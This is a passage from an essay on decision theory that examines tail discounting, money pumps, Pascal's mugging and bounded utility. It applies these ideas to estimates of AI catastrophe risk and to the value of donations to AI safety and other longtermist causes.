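Suppose option A gives a 1% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $10, while option B gives a 2% chance of $100 and a 49% chance of $10, and both otherwise pay nothing. B dominates A. But if the threshold is 3%, someone who drops improbable outcomes ignores the $100 prize in both options. After rescaling, A is worth 0.50 ÷ 0.99 × $10 = $5.05 and B is worth 0.49 ÷ 0.98 × $10 = $5.00, so they strictly prefer A, the dominated option. If they instead cut the best 3% and the worst 3% of the probability from each option, both are worth 0.48 ÷ 0.94 × $10, or about $5.11, and the tie-break favours B.

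Kosonen's main objection is that a tail discounter is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of choices that each follow from a person's own preferences but together leave them certain to be worse off than they could have been. Suppose the person ignores 1% at each end and compares two tickets. Both pay $1 with a probability of 98%. In the remaining 2% of cases, the safe ticket pays nothing, while the risky ticket's holder gains $1 or loses $1,000,000 on a coin toss.

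After the cuts, the safe ticket is worth 0.97 ÷ 0.98 × $1, or about $0.99. The risky ticket has only a 1% chance of the huge loss, so the cut removes that loss and the ticket is worth $1. The person prefers the risky ticket by about a cent, however large the loss. Yet if the coin toss were about to happen, they would much rather have nothing than face a 50% chance of losing $1,000,000.

A trader can exploit this. The person holds the risky ticket and knows that, if it leads to the coin toss, the trader will offer to cancel the toss and leave them with nothing. They know they would accept, so keeping the ticket amounts to holding the safe one, worth $0.99. The trader now offers to exchange it for a risky ticket that pays half a cent less in every case, with no later offer to cancel. They accept, because the new ticket is worth $0.995. If they had kept the original ticket and refused both offers,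 they would have been half a cent better off whatever happened.

They could avoid the loss by resolving at the start to refuse both offers. But they would then have to go through with the coin toss if it came up, and Kosonen argues that no reasonable view recommends this. She acknowledges the possible reply that calling such a commitment irrational merely assumes that preferring the risky ticket was irrational. She also notes that expected utility maximizers face money pumps too if utility has no upper limit. The case is still troubling without a trader, because whether a risk is negligible again depends on how much one considers at once. The person ignores the $1,000,000 loss when considering the whole ticket but not when considering the coin toss alone.

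### Cibinel's dilemma

Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, gives a more general reason to doubt repairs based on probability. Nicolausian discounting, which the philosopher Bradley Monton named after Nicolaus Bernoulli, means setting very small probabilities to zero before maximizing expected utility. Some lotteries contain only improbable outcomes, none of which one should ignore, so anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure for deciding which ones to drop. Cibinel argues that any precise procedure, including tail discounting, leads either to fanaticism or to cyclic preferences, and that letting the threshold vary with context does not help.

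Fanaticism means preferring any tiny chance of a large enough payoff to a sure and considerable good. Someone has cyclic preferences if, for example, they prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Gustafsson (2022) explains in *Money-Pump Arguments* that such a person can trade around the cycle and end up paying to get back what they started with.

Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, shows how tail discounting leads to a form of fanaticism. Suppose someone can either raise their chance of gaining a million units of utility from 49.9999% to 50.0001% or take one extra unit for certain. Raising the chance is worth 0.000002 × 1,000,000 = 2 units, so someone who maximizes expected utility gives up the sure unit. A tail discounter does the same, because both possible outcomes are far too probable to be ignored as tails. With a larger prize, an even smaller change in probability would be enough.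 Tarsney points out that real choices usually involve small changes to intermediate probabilities, as when a voter slightly changes a candidate's chance of winning.

Tarsney also constructs a rule, called quantile discounting, that avoids this result. It compares two options percentile by percentile and ignores any difference, however large, that affects a small enough part of the range. Suppose the rule ignores differences that affect 0.1% of the range, and there are 1,000 equally likely states. A person starts with 1,001 units in every state. A trader offers to add one unit in 999 states and take 1,000 units in the other, and then repeats the offer until each state has suffered the loss once. The rule recommends every trade. By the end, each state has gained 999 units and lost 1,000, so the person has 1,000 units for certain instead of 1,001. They prefer the 1,001, so their preferences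 are cyclic. An expected utility maximizer would refuse every trade, since each has an expected value of 0.999 − 1 = −0.001.

Such cycles can be very long, which makes them hard to exploit. If the person ignores only differences that affect less than one part in 10^15 of the range, a cycle needs at least 10^15 steps. Tarsney suggests that those who dislike fanaticism should allow people to have no settled preference between some options and form preferences as they choose. In the example, they could accept 999 trades and refuse the last. But they would then have 999 units in 999 of the states and 2,000 in the other, which is almost always worse than the 1,001 they started with. Tarsney grants that taking the policy this far might be unreasonable, though not obviously irrational.

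Smith's normic theory avoids these cycles if a person always ignores the same abnormal states, because they then maximize expected utility over the remaining states. But it does not avoid fanaticism about fair lotteries. In a fair lottery, no ticket's winning is abnormal, so if utility has no upper limit, a large enough prize justifies giving up a sure good for a single ticket, however many tickets there are.

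## Pascal's mugging and low-probability AI catastrophe

The best-known case of fanaticism is Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger exploits someone's readiness to act on tiny chances. In Bostrom's (2009) dialogue *Pascal's Mugging*, Pascal maximizes expected utility, thinks 2,000 happy days are twice as good as 1,000, and puts no upper limit on utility. A mugger who claims magical powers from the "Seventh Dimension" promises him a thousand quadrillion happy days in exchange for his money. Pascal is almost certain the mugger is lying, but as long as he gives the promise some probability above zero, the mugger can raise the reward until paying has the higher expected utility.

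Smith replaces the promise with a threat. A stranger demands his wallet and says that he will order a nuclear strike if Smith refuses. Suppose there is a one-in-a-billion chance that the stranger is telling the truth, and that the war would kill five billion people. Keeping the wallet then results in 5,000,000,000 × 0.000000001 = 5 expected deaths. At Adler's $6 million per death, the expected loss is $30 million, so someone who maximizes expected utility should hand the wallet over. Even at one in 100 billion, the expected loss is $300,000, and Smith points out that one could also count the survivors' suffering and all the people who would never be born.

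Kosonen explains why Pascal should not give the mugger's claim a probability of exactly zero. Someone who updates their beliefs in the standard way can never raise a probability from zero. Even if the mugger repeatedly took Pascal to the Seventh Dimension, Pascal would have to go on thinking the claim impossible.

Nicolausian discounting lets Pascal give the claim a small probability and still ignore it, provided the threshold is high enough. A threshold of one in a million is high enough to dismiss Smith's stranger, whose odds are one in a billion. Monton, who defended discounting in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), thinks people may choose their own threshold within reason. Kosonen reports that Monton's is about one in two quadrillion, because he treats 50 tails in a row from a fair coin as something that will not happen. Monton could not ignore the stranger at Smith's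 odds, which are about the chance of 30 tails in a row. Fiksel's threshold would not let Pascal ignore the stranger either, because it applies to expected harm, which the stranger makes large.

Philosophers had earlier defended thresholds with the St. Petersburg game, in which a player flips a fair coin until it lands heads and wins $2^n if that takes n flips. Each possible number of flips adds (1/2^n) × $2^n = $1 to the expected payoff, so the total is infinite. A player who ignores every sequence longer than 50 flips values the game at about $50, a much more sensible amount.

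Lundgren and Stefánsson set such arguments aside in 2020 partly because they rely on infinite sequences, which have little practical relevance. That reason doesn't apply to the mugging, which is a single choice with finite stakes. Their main reason is that thresholds have flaws that rule them out whatever their benefits. This would apply to the mugging too, but it doesn't settle what Pascal should do. Their dominance argument doesn't imply that he should pay either, since keeping the money leaves him better off in every state except the one where the mugger is honest.

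### Whether people may ignore extreme outcomes

Lundgren and Stefánsson took a firmer position in their 2023 reply to Smith, writing that "the most extreme risks should not be treated as *de minimis*".

Smith's reply about the grocery trip adapts a case from Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021). A driver is choosing between two grocery shops. The road to the nearer, cheaper shop passes diplomatic buildings, which slightly raises the chance of hitting an envoy's car, wrecking urgent negotiations and starting a nuclear war. Suppose the added chance is one in a trillion and the war would kill five billion people. The expected loss is 0.005 deaths, or $30,000, and no saving on groceries would offset that. Smith thinks the driver should choose by distance and price, because a war that started this way would be abnormal enough to ignore. Balfour's mugger warns Pascal that such choices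 will never end, since he will always have to ask which of his actions is least likely to destroy humanity.

An expected utility maximizer could reply that the other road also has remote dangers and nobody knows which road is worse. This reply is convincing for most real shopping trips, but not for Smith's case, where the driver has some evidence that one road is riskier.

Still, Smith's case supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. It is hard to believe that the chance of war should outweigh every ordinary consideration. But if the shops were equally near and cheap, the driver would have a reason to take the safer road, and Smith's own tie-break gives the same result. Lundgren and Stefánsson could therefore insist that an extreme outcome always matters, even if other considerations sometimes outweigh it. They would then need a theory that limits the weight of such an outcome without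 reducing it to zero.

### Refusing to pay without a threshold

One such theory puts a limit on utility. Suppose losing the wallet lowers utility by 1 unit and no outcome can be worse than −100 million. A one-in-a-billion chance of the worst outcome then lowers expected utility by at most 0.1 units, so Smith can take the threat into account and still keep his wallet, however many victims the stranger adds. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory require utility to have a limit, so Pascal in Bostrom's dialogue has already departed from them.

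However, if the limit is low enough to work, a slightly lower chance of success can outweigh any number of additional lives. Suppose a rescue can be worth at most 100 units, and saving ten billion lives is worth 99.9. Saving ten billion people for certain is then better than a 99.8% chance of saving any larger number, even a trillion trillion, because that chance is worth at most 0.998 × 100 = 99.8 units. Kosonen finds this implausible for moral decisions, where each additional life seems to matter as much as the one before.

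In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2019) proposed a different rule, under which people need only avoid stochastically dominated options. One option stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value, and a better chance of reaching some level. In an example from *Expected Value Fanaticism*, charity A saves one life for certain, while charity B has a 1% chance of saving 1,000. B saves ten lives on average but does not dominate A, because A gives a better chance of saving at least one life.

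Tarsney adds the donor's uncertainty about everything else. Suppose the donor cares about how much good the world contains in total, and is unsure of that total by many thousands of lives. One extra life barely changes the chance of reaching any particular total, while a 1% chance of 1,000 extra lives changes it about ten times as much. With enough background uncertainty, B dominates A, so the donor has to choose B, as expected utility theory recommends.

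If the mugger offers a one-in-a-billion chance of a reward, paying can raise the probability of reaching any given total by at most one in a billion, however large the reward is. If keeping the money raises the probability of reaching some total by more than that, paying does not dominate, and Tarsney thinks Pascal may refuse but does not have to. Tarsney sets no fixed threshold, because the point at which refusal becomes permissible depends on how uncertain a person is and what they would give up.

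This rule also passes Lundgren and Stefánsson's playground paint test. Any option that is statewise dominated is also stochastically dominated, so the analyst must prefer the harmless paint. The drawback is that someone's uncertainty about distant matters can change what they ought to do. A person with very little background uncertainty would be free to refuse even charity B, while someone with an enormous amount might have to accept gambles much like the mugger's.

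### How probable an AI catastrophe is

The 2020 paper doesn't mention AI, so its implications for AI are inferences. If no probability is small enough to ignore, improbability alone doesn't justify leaving an AI catastrophe out of a decision. How much the catastrophe should count then depends on how likely it is and, for anyone deciding whether to act, on how likely their own effort is to prevent it.

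In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Price (2023) responded to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday when AI was already causing harm. He argued that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He considered the objection that this principle invites Pascal's mugging, since people could block almost any project by claiming that it might end the world. He thought the objection reasonable in general but irrelevant to AI, where the claimed probabilities are "very far from tiny".

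The estimates Kosonen collected, which date from 2018 to 2021, support him. Toby Ord estimated a one in ten chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within a century, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. In a survey of AI researchers by Grace and colleagues, the median answer was a 5% chance that machines able to outperform people at every task would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill gave at least 0.1% within a century as a very conservative figure, which is still a million times the chance that Smith gave his stranger.

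These numbers are judgements rather than measured frequencies, and critics have called them too high. Price replied that risk managers often have nothing better. Before the space shuttle *Challenger* exploded in 1986, NASA's managers were aiming for a one-in-100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman estimated the risk at about one in 100. No large trials could have settled who was right. Someone who thinks the chance of an AI catastrophe is one in a billion disagrees with Ord about the evidence, and a threshold for ignoring small risks would not resolve that disagreement.

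Lundgren and Stefánsson's argument goes further than Price's, because Price still accepts a threshold. He suggested a crude upper limit on acceptable risk from AI that threatens the species, equal to the risk of a serious accident on a commercial flight, about one in 10 million. For eight billion people, a one-in-10-million chance of extinction amounts to 800 expected deaths. If developers released 1,000 systems that each carried this risk independently, the total risk would be about one in 10,000. So anyone using Price's limit would again face the local and global dilemma of whether to apply it to each system or to all of them together.

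There is a further difficulty in showing that a risk lies below any very low bar. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is the argument's being sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

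Suppose a report estimates the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion, but its argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in 1,000. The possibility of a flaw therefore contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million, which is almost all of the total probability. The total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

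A one-in-1,000 chance of a serious flaw may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and a paper can contain a serious error without being retracted. But if two independent arguments each have a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

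The same reasoning applies to an argument that advanced AI is safe. Suppose the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and that without it the risk would be Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1%. The argument then cannot bring the risk below 0.01 × 0.001, or one in 100,000, however low its own estimate is. A threshold such as Monton's is nearly useless for new technologies, because nobody can make an argument reliable enough to show that a risk falls below it. But the formula doesn't establish that AI is dangerous, because it leaves open how likely a catastrophe would be if the argument failed. It also makes the mugger harder to dismiss, since Pascal's reasons for calling him a liar could be mistaken too.

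### What one donor can change

A donor or researcher may accept that the risk of catastrophe is substantial but still think their own chance of preventing it is too small to matter. Kosonen examined this argument and two others. All three use Nicolausian discounting to attack longtermism, the view that the most important decisions matter mainly for their effects on the far future.

Kosonen discusses what she calls the Low Risks Argument, which holds that people should ignore catastrophes because they are so improbable. She answers that the estimated probabilities are above any reasonable threshold. Counting extinction in each separate hour as a different outcome could bring each probability below the threshold, but that only exploits the disjunction problem. Tail discounting doesn't support the argument either. She thinks there is a real chance of a future worse than extinction, because of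 human and animal suffering, and a real chance of a better one. Extinction therefore falls somewhere in the middle of the range of outcomes, so a tail discounter has to count it even if it is very improbable.

The Small Future Argument is that the future contains too few people to matter so much if we ignore remote possibilities such as space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen tests this by comparing ways of spending $10,000. The money saves about 2.5 lives if it goes to the Against Malaria Foundation. For AI safety, she uses deliberately low figures, starting with a 0.1% risk of a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction. If $1 billion removes 1% of that risk, it lowers the probability of catastrophe by 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. A $10,000 donation is one 100,000th of that money, so it lowers the probability by one in 10 billion.

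| Use of $10,000 | Reduction in the probability of catastrophe | Expected future lives needed to match 2.5 lives saved | Expected human future needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion | 265 years |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion | 900,000 years |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 83,000 trillion | 600 million years |

The last column assumes a steady population of 11 billion people who each live for 80 years. On these figures, AI safety beats malaria nets even if humanity never settles space. The weak point is the assumption that $1 billion removes 1% of the risk, a guess Kosonen takes from Greaves and MacAskill. If it removed a thousandth as much, the donation would match the nets only if there were 25 trillion future lives, or about 180,000 years at that population.

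The remaining argument, the No Difference Argument, is that a donor should ignore a one-in-10-billion chance of changing the outcome. This depends heavily on the threshold, since the chance is far below one in a million but 200,000 times Monton's limit. The argument also requires the donor to ignore small *differences* between options, which Kosonen shows can produce cyclic preferences. Suppose the threshold is 2%, which is implausibly high but keeps the numbers simple, and the risk from AI is 5%. A donor can save two lives from malaria, cut the AI risk to 3%, or cut it to 4% and save one life.

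Cutting the risk to 3% beats saving two lives, because a difference of two percentage points is large enough to count. Saving two lives beats the mixed option, because the donor ignores a difference of one point and two lives are better than one. But the mixed option beats cutting the risk to 3%, because the donor again ignores one point and one life is better than none.

### Many small chances together

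Kosonen's more general reply concerns an asteroid that will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. Many separate crews could each try, at a small cost, and each has only a tiny chance of success. Suppose there are 100,000 interceptors, each with an independent one-in-20,000 chance of stopping the asteroid. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^100,000 ≈ 99%

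If each crew ignores probabilities below one in 10,000, none of them launches and the asteroid hits. This reverses the local and global dilemma, since each crew ignores a small chance of preventing a disaster, while each mayor ignored a small chance of causing a death.

Crews who maximize expected utility do better. If all the others launch, one crew's chance of making the difference falls to about one in three million, because another interceptor will probably succeed. But with eight billion lives at stake, launching still saves about 2,700 lives in expectation, so each crew has ample reason to launch.

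To avoid the disaster while keeping a threshold, the crews would have to consider whether they have a good chance of success together. Monton similarly thinks that a person should assess their repeated choices together. *Some thoughts on fanaticism* applies this idea to seat belts. The chance of dying in a crash is tiny on a single drive but about one in 100 over a lifetime, so one can treat wearing a belt as a general commitment.

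Considering everyone's chances together also distinguishes the asteroid case from the mugging, because the mugger is no more likely to have magical powers if 100,000 people pay him than if one does. But the crews now need to know how many others face similar choices, which Kosonen admits seems impossible to estimate in general. A regulator who had to foresee every future chemical had much the same problem. Kosonen also notes that what a crew ought to do would depend on distant people it cannot affect.

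A consequentialist may object that an agent should weigh only what it controls. A single crew decides only whether it launches, not what the others do, so it cannot choose the 99% chance. Kosonen mentions possible answers, such as that people share in reasons that belong to a group, or that one crew's decision is evidence of what similar crews will decide, though neither will satisfy everyone. But the objection counts only against the attempt to rescue the threshold, because expected utility relies only on the one-in-three-million chance that each crew does control. Kosonen therefore concludes that discounting fails to undermine longtermism either way, because if people should consider the group's chances, they should not ignore the risk, and if they should consider only their own, discounting leads to disasters like the asteroid and is implausible.

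The asteroid case is more favourable than the AI case, however, because the 100,000 crews together have a 99% chance of success. On Kosonen's figures, 100,000 donors who each give $10,000 to AI safety would together lower the risk by only one in 100,000, or by one in 2,000 if the 5% survey estimate replaces 0.1%. A government that can spend the whole $1 billion controls this combined reduction directly, so it cannot use the small effect of a single donation as an excuse.
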